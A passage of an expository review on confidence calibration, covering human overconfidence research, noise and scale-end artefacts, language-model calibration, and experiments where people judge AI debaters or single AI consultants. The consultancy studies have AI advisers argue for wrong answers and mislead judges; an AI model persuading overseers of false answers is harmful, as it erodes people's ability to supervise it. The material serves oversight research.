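Except in the first row, their confidence nearly matched the share of heads. On the researchers' scale, the size of the majority and the number of spins should have counted equally, but the size of the majority counted almost six times as much.

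However, the students in this experiment erred mostly toward underconfidence. They were overconfident only after three or five spins, and by at most 8 percentage points.

Students made larger errors when one answer was unlikely from the start. Another 40 students judged whether coins favoured heads, and the chance of this before any spins varied between coins. When that chance was 10% and a coin then landed heads 7 times out of 10, the correct probability that it favoured heads was 36%, but the median answer was 60%. Raters who look for rare faults face the same problem. If one output in ten is faulty, and a rater spots a warning sign five times as common in faulty outputs as in sound ones, the chance that this output is faulty is only about 36%.

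Another of the experiments produced something like the hard-easy effect, without any quiz questions that a writer could have picked to mislead. Fifty students had to say which of two kinds of coin they were dealing with. After 9 heads in 12 spins, they were 75% confident that the coin was the kind that lands heads 60% of the time rather than 50%. The correct figure was 72%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads only 25% of the time, they should have been almost certain, but their confidence rose only to 80%. They seem to have considered how well the spins fitted one kind of coin and largely ignored how badly they fitted the other. This made them slightly overconfident when the two kinds were hard to tell apart and far too cautious when it was easy.

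The theory is harder to test outside games of chance because researchers have no spins to count. In one study from the same draft, students interviewed a stranger for five minutes and then played a game in which each player could cooperate or compete. Beforehand, they predicted some of their own choices and some of the stranger's. They were 84% confident about their own choices and were right 81% of the time. They were 83% confident about the stranger's but were right only 68% of the time.

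Tversky and Griffin argued that people know much more about themselves than about a stranger but do not adjust their confidence to match. The result fits this explanation, but the students may also have predicted themselves so well because they could simply do what they had said they would do.

Expertise does not reliably prevent overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky's *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992, reprinted 2002) lists physicians, lawyers, engineers and security analysts among the groups in which researchers had found it. Weather forecasters were an exception, but they soon learn whether their forecasts were right, an advantage that raters lack if they never learn which of their verdicts were right.

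### Overconfidence on randomly chosen questions

Griffin and Tversky also tested the claim that overconfidence comes from how researchers choose their questions. Brenner and colleagues report that Griffin and Tversky picked pairs of US states at random and asked people which state ranked higher on some attribute, such as population. On the population questions, people were 75% confident and 68% correct. They were overconfident about every attribute in the study, and more overconfident about the harder ones. If Gigerenzer and colleagues were right, randomly chosen questions should have produced neither the overconfidence nor its increase with difficulty.

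Defenders of the 1991 theory could reply that the researchers sampled from the wrong reference class, as they could about Hoffrage's list of the largest American cities. That reply is less convincing here because the states are a complete and familiar set, and nobody had to pick a cut-off such as 100,000 inhabitants.

The students in Konstanz were well calibrated on random pairs of German cities, but *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1996) points out that those questions were relatively easy. The students got 71.7% correct, which is close to the point where overconfidence in quizzes usually disappears. The objection is reasonable, but the state questions were less than 4 points harder, and people were about 8 points more overconfident on them, so something other than difficulty probably contributed. Kahneman and Tversky called difficulty the major cause of overconfidence,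 though not the only one.

Brenner and colleagues also cited broader evidence, a summary by Juslin, Olsson and Björkman of about 25 data sets, all with randomly sampled questions. Across all of them, average confidence roughly matched accuracy, as Gigerenzer and colleagues would expect. But people were overconfident in all five data sets where they got 65% or less correct, by 7 points on average, and underconfident in all four where they got more than 78% correct, by 5 points on average.

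Brenner and colleagues acknowledged that this pattern comes partly from the way researchers calculate overconfidence. Lower accuracy tends to produce a larger figure, whatever people are thinking. Brenner and colleagues also said they knew of no evidence that random sampling reduces overconfidence beyond its effect on difficulty. Juslin, Winman and Olsson later replied that selected questions produce more overconfidence even at equal difficulty.

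Going by the 25 data sets, raters who see a random sample of all of a developer's outputs may have about the right level of confidence on average. If the developer randomly samples only the most difficult outputs, the raters will probably be overconfident, even though nobody has picked out misleading cases.

### One person or everyone with the same profile

R. S. May was the first to report that people can be overconfident about single answers yet underestimate how many they got right, according to Brenner and colleagues and to Kahneman and Tversky. In May's study of what students knew about psychology, published in 1987 and 1988, the students got 72% of the questions right. Their average confidence in single answers was 81%, but they estimated that they had got only 63% right.

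The count was therefore as inaccurate as item confidence but in the opposite direction, so averaging the two would have given exactly the right answer by luck. The same average would have been about 10 points too low on the city questions in Konstanz and about 6 points too high on the general-knowledge questions.

The gap may arise because one question asks for a probability and the other for a frequency, or because people think about different evidence when answering each. Brenner and colleagues separated these explanations by giving everyone the same evidence and asking for either a probability or a percentage.

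First, 206 Stanford students filled in a personality inventory. The researchers sorted them into eight profiles based on whether they rated themselves as more extroverted or introverted, analytic or intuitive, and adaptive or decisive. The students then answered 50 yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they enjoyed gambling or were often late for class, and chose one occupation from each of 28 pairs.

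Another 39 students tried to predict these 78 answers for two of the profiles. Both profiles were decisive, but one was extrovert and intuitive and the other was introvert and analytic. Some students were told that the profile belonged to a particular person, whom the researchers had picked at random and identified by initials. They predicted each of that person's answers and gave the probability that each prediction was right. The other students predicted which answer most people with the profile had given and estimated what percentage had given it. Both groups used a scale from 50% to 100%.

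The correct figure is the same for both tasks. If 60% of the people with a profile enjoy gambling, a randomly chosen person with that profile has a 60% chance of enjoying it. The predictors also had the same evidence for both, three words about someone's personality.

The two groups gave almost the same numbers. Brenner and colleagues compared them on all 78 items for each profile and found 8 differences for one profile and 10 for the other. Their test would produce about 8 per profile by chance alone. With only 39 predictors, they could have missed small differences on single items. But an overall gap as large as the one in Konstanz, where item confidence and the count differed by 16 to 18 points, would have been hard to miss.

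Both groups were also overconfident. Their mean confidence across all items was 72.1%, but their predictions were right only 59.6% of the time. For the introvert profile, the predictors who gave percentages put the average majority at 72%, when the true figure was 56%. Their estimates were too high on 87% of the items.

#### Judging by resemblance

To find out what the predictors were doing, the researchers asked another 127 people which answer to each question was more representative of a profile, meaning more typical of that sort of person. They also asked other students to estimate how common each answer was among their fellow students in general, without mentioning any profile. These estimates served as base rates. The researchers then calculated how closely the averages for each item matched:

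| Correlation between | Introvert profile | Extrovert profile |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and judgments of what was typical | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Predictions and actual answers | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Estimated base rates and actual answers | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The predictions were nearly interchangeable with judgments of what was typical. They were also less accurate than the base rates estimated by people who had not seen the profile, so the predictors would have done better to ignore it and estimate what most students would say. This fits Griffin and Tversky's view well. A profile can create a vivid impression of someone who loves parties and hates making lists, but it is weak evidence about how that person answered any one question.

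The correlations compare averages over many people, so they do not prove that each predictor judged by resemblance. They also do not explain why mean confidence was 72% in particular.

Brenner and colleagues repeated the study in Hebrew at Tel Aviv University, where 86 people each made predictions about an individual with one of the profiles. The five most accurate won $20 each. Participants were 76.9% confident and 56.7% correct, so they were overconfident by 20.2 points. Their predictions again correlated strongly with what other people considered typical, at 0.93 and 0.90. The replication confirms the overconfidence and the role of resemblance, but it does not repeat the comparison between probabilities and percentages because the researchers reported no results for a group giving percentages.

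#### What follows for a rater

If these results carry over to raters, rewording the question will not help unless it also changes the evidence they consider. If a developer replaced "How likely is it that this answer contains an error?" with "Out of 100 answers like this one, how many contain an error?", the rater would still form the same impression of the answer and probably give much the same number. Gigerenzer and his critics agreed that frequency wording reduces some other reasoning errors, but here the rater would have to consider something new, such as how often similar answers have turned out to be wrong.

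The predictors in this experiment estimated what percentage of other people had given an answer, whereas the students in Konstanz made count judgments, estimating how many of their own answers were right. Someone estimating their own score can draw on past tests and a general sense of their ability, but nobody in the personality experiment had comparable experience of people with a given profile. The results therefore do not show that raters would overestimate their own accuracy, and May's figures and the Konstanz experiments suggest that they would often underestimate it.

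The experiment also tested only half of the explanation, showing that changing the scale makes little difference when the evidence stays the same. To test the other half, the researchers could have asked the predictors how many of their 78 predictions they expected to be right. If Griffin and Tversky's view is correct, the predictors should have expected well under 72% to be right, because they would have considered how hard it is to guess a stranger's answers.

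Other research on this second half is mixed. Stone and colleagues' experiments with rings and balls support it, but the explanations Fleisig and Zakay's students gave for their estimates count against both it and the 1991 account.

### The 1996 exchange

Kahneman and Tversky, who had started the research on judgmental shortcuts that Gigerenzer criticised, replied to him in 1996. Gigerenzer answered them in the same issue of the journal with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996). Much of the exchange concerns other supposed errors, but the part on overconfidence bears directly on whether to trust a rater's count.

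Kahneman and Tversky said the gap between confidence in single answers and estimates of the total number correct was no problem for them, because they had already distinguished two ways of making a judgment in 1979. Someone who takes the inside view thinks about how the particular case might turn out, while someone who takes the outside view asks how similar cases usually turn out. People tend to prefer the inside view. For example, students and professors underestimate how long their projects will take, even though they know they are usually too optimistic. This would also explain why many students in Konstanz were certain of each answer and still expected some to be wrong.

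Their best argument was that asking for a frequency does not by itself make people accurate, because people often misjudge frequencies in the same ways as probabilities. The personality experiment is a good example.

Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed all frequency judgments are accurate, and that the 1991 theory specifies when they will be too low. He was right about the theory, but his one-sided table from 1991 had invited the criticism. Even in the reply, he wrote that overconfidence "completely disappears" under appropriate conditions, without mentioning the counts on the city questions.

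His best argument was that the distinction between inside and outside views does not predict when a frequency judgment will help. If the theory is only that people consult different evidence, it is consistent with a count that is accurate, too low or too high.

The Konstanz students estimated that they had answered almost the same number of questions correctly in both sets, although they got about nine more right out of 50 on the cities. If their estimates reflected a sound general sense of how difficult the task was, they should have been much higher for the cities. The 1991 theory explained this by people's experience of earlier tests. Griffin and Tversky also mentioned past experience, so the result does not refute them, but they had not predicted it.

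Neither account easily fits May's results. According to the 1991 theory, either the count or item confidence should have been accurate, but May's students were off by 9 points on both. A mixture of ordinary and misleading questions could produce this pattern. Griffin and Tversky's account also allows for it, but does not explain why the count was as much as 9 points too low.

The two sides also disagreed about whether overconfidence is an error. Kahneman and Tversky noted that in most experiments the researchers had told people to match their confidence to their accuracy, so anyone whose figures don't match has been too optimistic or has used the scale wrongly. They gave the example of a surgeon who tells a patient she is 99% confident of a complete recovery, when only 75% of the patients she tells this recover completely. The patient would have good reason to be upset. Kahneman and Tversky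 have the better argument on this point, because a developer who relies on raters' stated confidence is in much the same position as the patient.

A later article, *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, argues that Kahneman and Tversky had made Gigerenzer sound more extreme than he was. It says he complained that psychologists had taken particular standards for granted, but did not deny that there are standards for judging single cases.

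The two sides were close on why item confidence and counts differ. Collins reviewed the exchange in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* and concluded that they largely agreed about overconfidence. Gigerenzer (2001) later wrote that probabilities for single events and frequencies may differ systematically when people have different reference classes in mind. That explanation is hard to distinguish from saying that people consult different evidence. A developer who wants a useful count therefore has to know what raters will compare the batch with. A rater who has mostly worked on deliberately difficult outputs may expect another difficult batch and set the count too low, even if the new outputs are easy.

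## The view that noise and scale limits produce much of the pattern

A rater who feels equally sure of two verdicts may give one 80% and the other 70%, for no particular reason. In the 1990s several psychologists showed that this random variation can make unbiased people look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If they are right, the hard-easy effect is a poor test of whether people weigh evidence badly, and it gives little support to either side in the 1996 exchange.

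### Noise on a scale with two ends

Suppose a rater accurately senses how likely each verdict is to be right, but reports a figure 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half, on a scale from 50% to 100%. When a verdict has a 75% chance of being right, the rater reports 65% or 85%, and the errors cancel out. When a verdict is a pure guess, the errors would produce 40% or 60%, but the scale stops at 50%, so the rater reports 50% or 60%. When a verdict is certain to be right, the errors would produce 90% or 110%, so the rater reports 90% or 100%.

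| True chance of being right | Report after a downward error | Report after an upward error | Average report | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 55% | +5 |
| 75% | 65% | 85% | 75% | 0 |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | −5 |

This unbiased rater shows a hard-easy effect that changes direction at 75%, as in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quizzes. The change comes at 75% because that is the middle of the scale. A rater who paid no attention and spread their reports evenly over the scale would also average 75%. They would be 25 points overconfident on a batch where half their verdicts were right, and 25 points underconfident on a batch where all were right.

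Juslin and colleagues call this a scale-end effect. They estimated the noise from almost 40,000 answers collected in their laboratory at Uppsala University, and found that reports typically stray by about 14 points. In their model, that much noise makes unbiased people about 6 points overconfident when they get half the questions right and 6 points underconfident when they get all of them right. Applying the same estimate to other experiments gives a rough idea of how much of their overconfidence came from the ends of the scale:

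| Judgments | % correct | Overconfidence found (points) | Expected from scale ends alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstanz, selected questions (first experiment) | 52.9 | 13.8 | 5 |
| Personality predictions at Stanford | 59.6 | 12.5 | 4 |
| Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1977 quizzes | 63.8 | 8.6 | 3 |
| Populations of US states | 68 | 7 | 2 |
| Konstanz, random pairs of cities (first experiment) | 71.7 | −0.9 | 1 |

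The limits of the scale explain about a third of the overconfidence in the first four rows. They could explain more if the people in those experiments made noisier judgments than the people in Uppsala, but probably not all of it.

A scale from 0% to 100% has ends too. Suppose a rater reports how likely each output is to be unsafe. If some of the outputs they put at 100% deserved only 90%, and some they put at 0% deserved 10%, their figures look too extreme at both ends. Juslin and colleagues warn that nobody can separate the effect of noise from real overconfidence on this scale.

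### Accuracy on both sides of the comparison

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so plotting it against accuracy uses the same accuracy figure twice. Any chance variation in that figure then produces a downward slope. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency.

Suppose four raters are all 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time in the long run. In one short batch, two are lucky and get 80% right, while the other two get 70%. The lucky raters now look 5 points underconfident and the unlucky ones 5 points overconfident. The correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is −1, although the four raters are identical.

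This much luck is normal even with 50 verdicts. If a developer ranks raters by accuracy on 50 audit items and finds that the worst raters are also the most overconfident, the pattern may be due only to luck. Joshua Klayman and colleagues devised a simple remedy in 1999, splitting the items into two halves and measuring difficulty on one and overconfidence on the other.

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, went further and asked when the effect would fail to appear. The algebra is short:

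covariance(accuracy, overconfidence) = covariance(accuracy, confidence) − variance(accuracy)

In a hard-easy effect, the left-hand side is negative. It must be negative if mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Merkle found that, with realistic amounts of noise, the effect appears on practically every test except those where people are certain of almost every answer. It appears both in people who are perfectly calibrated on each item and in people whose confidence is unrelated to the questions, such as students who finish a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. Merkle concluded that the effect cannot help psychologists choose between explanations of confidence.

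That conclusion is right about the direction of the effect but less informative about its size. In Merkle's model, tests differ in difficulty only by chance, whereas some batches of AI outputs really are harder than others. A perfectly calibrated rater might have a true accuracy that averages 75% and varies between batches with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each 10-point drop in measured accuracy would then produce about 2.7 points of apparent overconfidence with 50 verdicts per batch, but only 0.4 points with 500. A large hard-easy effect in long series of verdicts would still need some other explanation.

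### The same answers, sorted two ways

Noise also helps explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about confidence. One group studied how people revise their opinions in response to evidence, with tasks like Tversky's coins. They looked at what people reported when the correct figure was, say, 90%, and generally found the reports too cautious. Calibration researchers instead looked at how often people were right when they reported 90%, and found them overconfident.

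Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending on how they analysed it. They then reproduced both results with a model in which people report their true judgments with random error.

The rater with the 10-point errors shows how this can happen. Suppose they give 100 verdicts that are certain to be right and another 100 that each have a 90% chance of being right. They report 100% for half of the certain verdicts and 90% for the rest, which averages 95%, so they seem 5 points underconfident on that group. They also report 100% for 50 of the verdicts that have a 90% chance. Of the 100 verdicts they reported at 100%, about 95 will therefore be right, and on those the rater seems 5 points overconfident.

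Psychologists studying how the mind works have good reason to distrust both results, but a developer sees only the raters' reports. If the developer accepts every verdict given with 100% confidence without a second review, about five in a hundred will be wrong, whatever the cause. Knowing that the cause is noise mainly affects the choice of remedy, since telling raters to be more modest would not make their reports steadier.

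Brenner and colleagues replied that mean confidence minus accuracy stays the same however researchers sort the answers. In their personality experiment, they fitted one line to predict the true percentages from the estimates and another to predict the estimates from the true percentages. The lines had very different slopes because the correlation was only 0.22, but they crossed at the averages, 72% for the estimates and 56% for the true figures. The choice of analysis therefore cannot produce the 16-point gap. Their reply does not answer the argument about scale ends, which do change the averages, though by too little to account for 16 points.

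### A review of 130 sets of questions

Juslin and colleagues wanted to find out how much of the hard-easy effect was real, so they collected the results available to them in June 1998 for two-answer general-knowledge questions with a half-range scale. They classed a set of questions as representative only if the original researchers had defined a natural set, such as all the countries in the world, and drawn from it at random, and they classed all other sets as selected.

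| | Selected samples | Representative samples |
|---|---|---|
| Number of data sets | 95 | 35 |
| Mean item confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Proportion correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9 | 1 |
| Average error in either direction (points) | 10 | 3 |

People were equally confident about both kinds of questions but got fewer of the selected ones right. The theory of cues and reference classes predicts this result.

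Kahneman and Tversky had objected that representative questions were merely easier. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared the 12 representative data sets in which people got less than 70% right with 29 selected ones of the same difficulty. Accuracy averaged 65% in both groups, but overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 on the representative ones. So the way researchers choose questions seems to matter even at equal difficulty, though the data came from separate studies that also differed in other ways.

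That leaves 5 points of overconfidence on hard questions that nobody had chosen to be misleading. Scale-end effects would produce about 3 of those points. Linear dependency may account for some of the rest, because a data set can turn out hard partly because the random draw included unusually many misleading questions.

Juslin and colleagues tested these two mechanisms on 17 representative data sets from their own laboratory. They fitted a line relating overconfidence to accuracy, then corrected for each mechanism. A slope of −0.63 means that overconfidence rises by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy.

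| Data | Slope | Share of variation in overconfidence that accuracy explains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.63 | 51% |
| Corrected for scale ends | −0.41 | 31% |
| Corrected for linear dependency | −0.42 | 23% |
| Corrected for both | −0.20 | 6% |

With both corrections, the line predicts only 3 points of overconfidence when people get half the answers in a set right, and 6 points of underconfidence when they get them all right. The researchers advised caution because each correction rests on assumptions and the errors could add up. The estimate is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the final slope runs from −0.47 to +0.07, which is consistent with either no effect or a fairly substantial one.

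Even so, the review supports both the noise account and the item-selection account, which are compatible. Noise and linear dependency explain much of why overconfidence varies with difficulty, while the choice of questions explains why overconfidence is higher overall in one kind of study than in the other.

Another result from the review may be more useful to a developer, who sees raters' confidence long before learning their accuracy. When Juslin and colleagues sorted the data sets by mean confidence instead of accuracy, overconfidence did not reliably rise or fall with confidence for either kind of question. It stayed near zero on representative questions and at a higher level on selected ones. If raters of AI outputs are similar, a developer has no reason to discount a batch with a mean confidence of 80% more than one with a mean of 65%. It would matter more whether someone had picked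 the outputs because they were difficult or misleading.

### What noise leaves unexplained

Juslin and colleagues proposed a demanding test for a real overconfidence bias. Noise and the ends of the scale push people towards overconfidence when accuracy is below 75% and towards underconfidence when it is above, so a real bias should still appear above 75%. They found no study with representative questions, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. They also pointed out that people were right 51% and 49% of the time on two of Griffin and Tversky's three topics about US states. At that level, a scale that starts at 50% leaves hardly any room for underconfidence.

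The test is a little too demanding because, at 85% accuracy, the limits of the confidence scale alone should make people appear 2 or 3 points underconfident. This would hide real overconfidence of the same size.

Tversky's coin experiments are also largely immune to these criticisms. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities, so luck didn't affect the measure of accuracy, and they reported medians, which change little when random errors go in both directions. When the correct answer is 36% and the median answer is 60%, people have misjudged the evidence. Juslin and colleagues' results at most remove one support for Griffin and Tversky's account, the hard-easy effect in quizzes, although Juslin and colleagues thought that the results, if correct, refuted the account.

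They also limited their conclusion to general-knowledge questions and acknowledged that biases might operate in other tasks. People answering a quiz rely mostly on what they know about the world, whereas a rater has to judge the quality of an AI output that is often persuasive. The review cannot show that raters weigh that kind of evidence well.

### Counts that move towards expectations

The same kind of reasoning applies when people estimate their total score. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, started from the idea that people finish a test with only an imperfect impression of how well they did. A sensible person combines that impression with what they expected beforehand:

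estimated score = w × score expected beforehand + (1 − w) × impression of the score

The weight w is larger when the impression is less reliable. By Bayes' rule, w equals the variance of the impression's errors divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the scores the person thought possible.

Suppose a rater expects to get 35 verdicts out of 50 right. They estimate their score by giving that expectation a weight of 0.2 and their impression of how the batch went a weight of 0.8. If the batch is hard and they get only 25 right, their estimate will average 27. If it is easy and they get 45 right, it will average 43. The estimate is too high on the hard batch and too low on the easy one, but the rater has reasoned correctly, because their impression is noisy and should be adjusted toward what they expected.

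Moore and Healy tested this with 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Right after each quiz, the students used sliders to give a probability for each score from 0 to 10, and the researchers computed the expected score from these probabilities. A proper scoring rule rewarded honest answers. The students then saw the correct answers and marked their own quiz.

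| Quizzes | Actual score | Estimated score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

Before seeing a quiz, the students expected a score of 5.36 on average, and their estimates erred toward that score on both the easy and the hard quizzes. Experience didn't remove these errors. On the hard quizzes, the average error fell from 1.15 in the first three rounds to 0.69 in the next three, but it was still 0.63 at the end.

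The theory also implies that people who are less sure of their score should lean more on their expectations. The students who gave wider ranges overestimated more on hard quizzes and underestimated more on easy ones, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.45.

The hard quizzes are weaker evidence than they look because the actual scores were close to zero. A student who got nothing right but gave any probability to a score of 1 or 2 would overestimate their score, whatever they had expected beforehand. This is another scale-end effect, since the number of correct answers cannot go below zero. Moore and Healy intended their theory to apply where no such limits exist, but these quizzes do not test it under those conditions.

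The errors were also small. Actual scores rose by 8.15 from the hard quizzes to the easy ones, and estimates rose by 7.14, or 88% as much. In the first Konstanz experiment, the students' counts rose only 15% as much as their scores from the selected questions to the cities. Moore and Healy's formula can reproduce the Konstanz counts only if those students expected to get about 25 out of 50 and gave that expectation a weight of about 0.85.

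The test's format is one likely reason the Konstanz students learned so little from taking it. Moore and Healy's examples are open questions, such as what the capital of the United States is, and people can usually tell whether they know the answer. When a question has two possible answers, half of all pure guesses are right, and the person cannot tell which half. Many raters of AI outputs also choose between two labels and, like the Konstanz students, get no feedback, so their counts may follow their expectations more closely than Moore and Healy's results suggest.

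Besides being wrong on average, people can be too sure of their count. Moore and Healy took the narrowest range of scores to which each student gave roughly 90% probability. Overall, these ranges had an average stated probability of 90.5% but contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time. That rate was much higher for estimates made just after a quiz, at 85.6%, and lowest for those made beforehand, at 55.1%. Moore and Healy call this excessive certainty overprecision, to distinguish it from overestimating one's score. They point out that confidence in a single answer mixes the two, because being too sure of an answer is the same as overestimating the chance that it is right. They think this might be why Gigerenzer and colleagues found more overconfidence in single answers than in counts.

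### Whether language models show the effect

Some psychologists attribute overconfidence to motives such as the wish to think well of oneself. If such motives were the main cause of the hard-easy effect, a system with no self-esteem to protect should not show it.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 language models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and mostly underconfident on easier questions about science and reading comprehension.

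Linear dependency could have produced part of that pattern, but the researchers also designed a test that avoids it. In LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and current age and guesses the age at which they will die. It then gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the correct probability from US government life tables, so luck did not affect measured accuracy. When the guess had to be within one year, the models were 34.2% confident, but the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and the true probability was 92.0%.

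The ends of the scale cannot explain much of this either, because random errors would have to span most of the scale to lift an average from 9.6% to 34.2%. The models really did adjust their confidence too little when the task became harder. That is still a form of regression, but Juslin and colleagues described this form as more genuine than measurement error because it would recur if researchers repeated the test.

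The hard-easy effect was far weaker in models that reason at length before answering. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence adjusted fully to difficulty and 1 means roughly that it did not adjust at all. The five reasoning models averaged 0.168 and the six others 0.732. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, scored 0.996. The reasoning models' confidence also correlated much more strongly with the true probabilities (0.94 against 0.48). This fits the view that the effect shrinks as confidence becomes a better guide to accuracy.

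Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, also asked models for counts. They gave three older models groups of ten science questions, ranging from high school to expert level. In one condition, the models answered the questions and estimated how many they had got right. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 24.4% of the expert physics questions correctly, and its calibration error was 65 points, nearly all of which must have been overestimation. On high school biology, it answered 88.1% correctly and its error was 11 points.

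In another condition, the researchers asked for the estimate in a separate prompt from the questions. Claude's error on expert physics fell to 16.7 points, but its error on college biology rose from 7.9 to 17.1 points, now mostly from estimates that were too low. Claude became less confident overall without getting much better at telling hard questions from easy ones, while GPT-4o did become more sensitive to difficulty.

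Xu and colleagues compared the models with the students in Moore and Healy's experiment and concluded that the models responded less to difficulty than people do. The comparison is rough because the students answered different questions, which were probably easier to judge.

These findings show that a hard-easy effect can arise without any wish to look good, but they do not rule out a role for people's motives. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers train them further on human preferences. Michael and colleagues suggest that this training may make models sound surer if people prefer confident answers, so human motives could still influence the models indirectly. The first Konstanz experiment also provides some direct evidence of motives in people. Its prize made students more confident but no more accurate, and neither noise nor the limits of the scale can easily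 explain that.

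## Are people overconfident when they judge single AI outputs?

Most of the evidence so far comes from quiz questions. Since 2023, however, several research teams have shown people AI systems' answers or arguments, recorded how confident people were in each verdict, and checked the verdicts against known answers. People were overconfident in most of these experiments. The rise in their confidence was least justified when they heard from a single adviser.

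Much of this research is about how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and it compares two set-ups. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and about half the time the researchers assign the wrong one without telling the judge. Consultancy is closer to ordinary rating, in which a person usually sees one output and nobody points out its faults.

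### The first debate experiments

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges hard questions about science fiction stories the judges had not read. Advisers had read the story and could show the judge short quotations from it. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them from its debating team, served as both advisers and judges. In some sessions, the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human advisers.

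After each round, the judge divided 100% between two possible answers and decided whether to continue. The researchers scored the final division with this formula:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

Like the Brier score, this rule rewards judges for reporting their true confidence, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who says 50% scores −1, and a judge who gives 99% to the wrong answer scores −6.6. The judges competed on a leaderboard and learned the correct answer after every session, so they had a reason and an opportunity to calibrate their confidence.

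| Advisers | Sessions | % correct | Expected calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84 | 11 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74 | 17 |
| Two AI advisers (debate) | 87 | 78 | 16 |
| One AI adviser (consultancy) | 76 | 80 | 17 |

In all four conditions, judges were overconfident when they were 90% to 100% confident in an answer. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

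Random noise alone could produce the pattern in human debates, so it is not good evidence of a general bias. Noise explains the human consultancies less well, since the overconfidence there extended below 90%.

Some of the overconfidence in the most confident judgments may also come from the answer key. In human debates, judges were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. But some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, and the researchers estimated that even an excellent judge would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time.

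Small samples also inflate the calibration errors in the table. If 76 verdicts were spread evenly over five levels of confidence, a perfectly calibrated judge would still show an error of about 8 points by chance. With 154 verdicts, the error would be about 6 points.

The scores are more worrying, because in every condition judges would have done better by giving the same verdicts and always stating their overall accuracy as their confidence. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other conditions. Without the penalty for extra rounds, the averages are roughly −0.76 for human debates and −0.95 to −1.04 for the rest. Constant confidence would have scored −0.63 in human debates and −0.72 to −0.83 elsewhere. Under a logarithmic rule, a few very confident mistakes are enough to cause this difference.

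In 91% of the debates, judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so any overconfidence came from what they heard afterwards. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Judges can't easily lower their confidence to allow for a passage they don't know exists. In human debates, the opponent could quote that passage, but a quarter of the judges' mistakes in those debates came when they stopped after the first round.

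Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found instead that judges in debates were underconfident, though better calibrated than judges in consultancies. The study used questions from the same collection, with AI models as the advisers. In the main test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who had no adviser.

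The published figures give a rough idea of how underconfident the judges were. When judges only read a finished debate, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If accuracy was 88% overall, the remaining verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, although judges were less than 75% confident in each of them.

Several features of the experiment could have produced this. The questions were fairly easy once a judge had heard a debate, and people tend to be underconfident on easy sets. The scale also ran only from 5% to 95%, so a judge who was certain had to say 95%. Finally, the judges were atypical raters. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, trained them over several weeks and kept the 21 who agreed best with others and explained their verdicts well. They did not use the correct answers to choose the judges, but people who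 judge carefully may also state their confidence more carefully.

### What a single adviser does to confidence

Comparing different experiments doesn't show whether the questions or the advisers caused the overconfidence. More recent studies asked people for a verdict before and after they received the AI's advice. The people and the questions were the same both times, so any change in calibration had to come from the advice.

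In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people in the United States to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds, then answered again. The study collected 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two.

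| | % correct before | % correct after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 | 0.266 | 0.335 |

The judges started out slightly worse than someone who always says 50%, which scores 0.25. Debate made them better than that baseline, while consultancy made them much worse.

After consultancy, accuracy alone accounts for 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240 of the score. The remaining 0.095 is calibration error minus resolution. Resolution cannot be negative, so calibration error was at least 0.095, which means confidence and accuracy typically differed by at least 31 points. The same calculation after debate gives a typical gap of at least 15 points.

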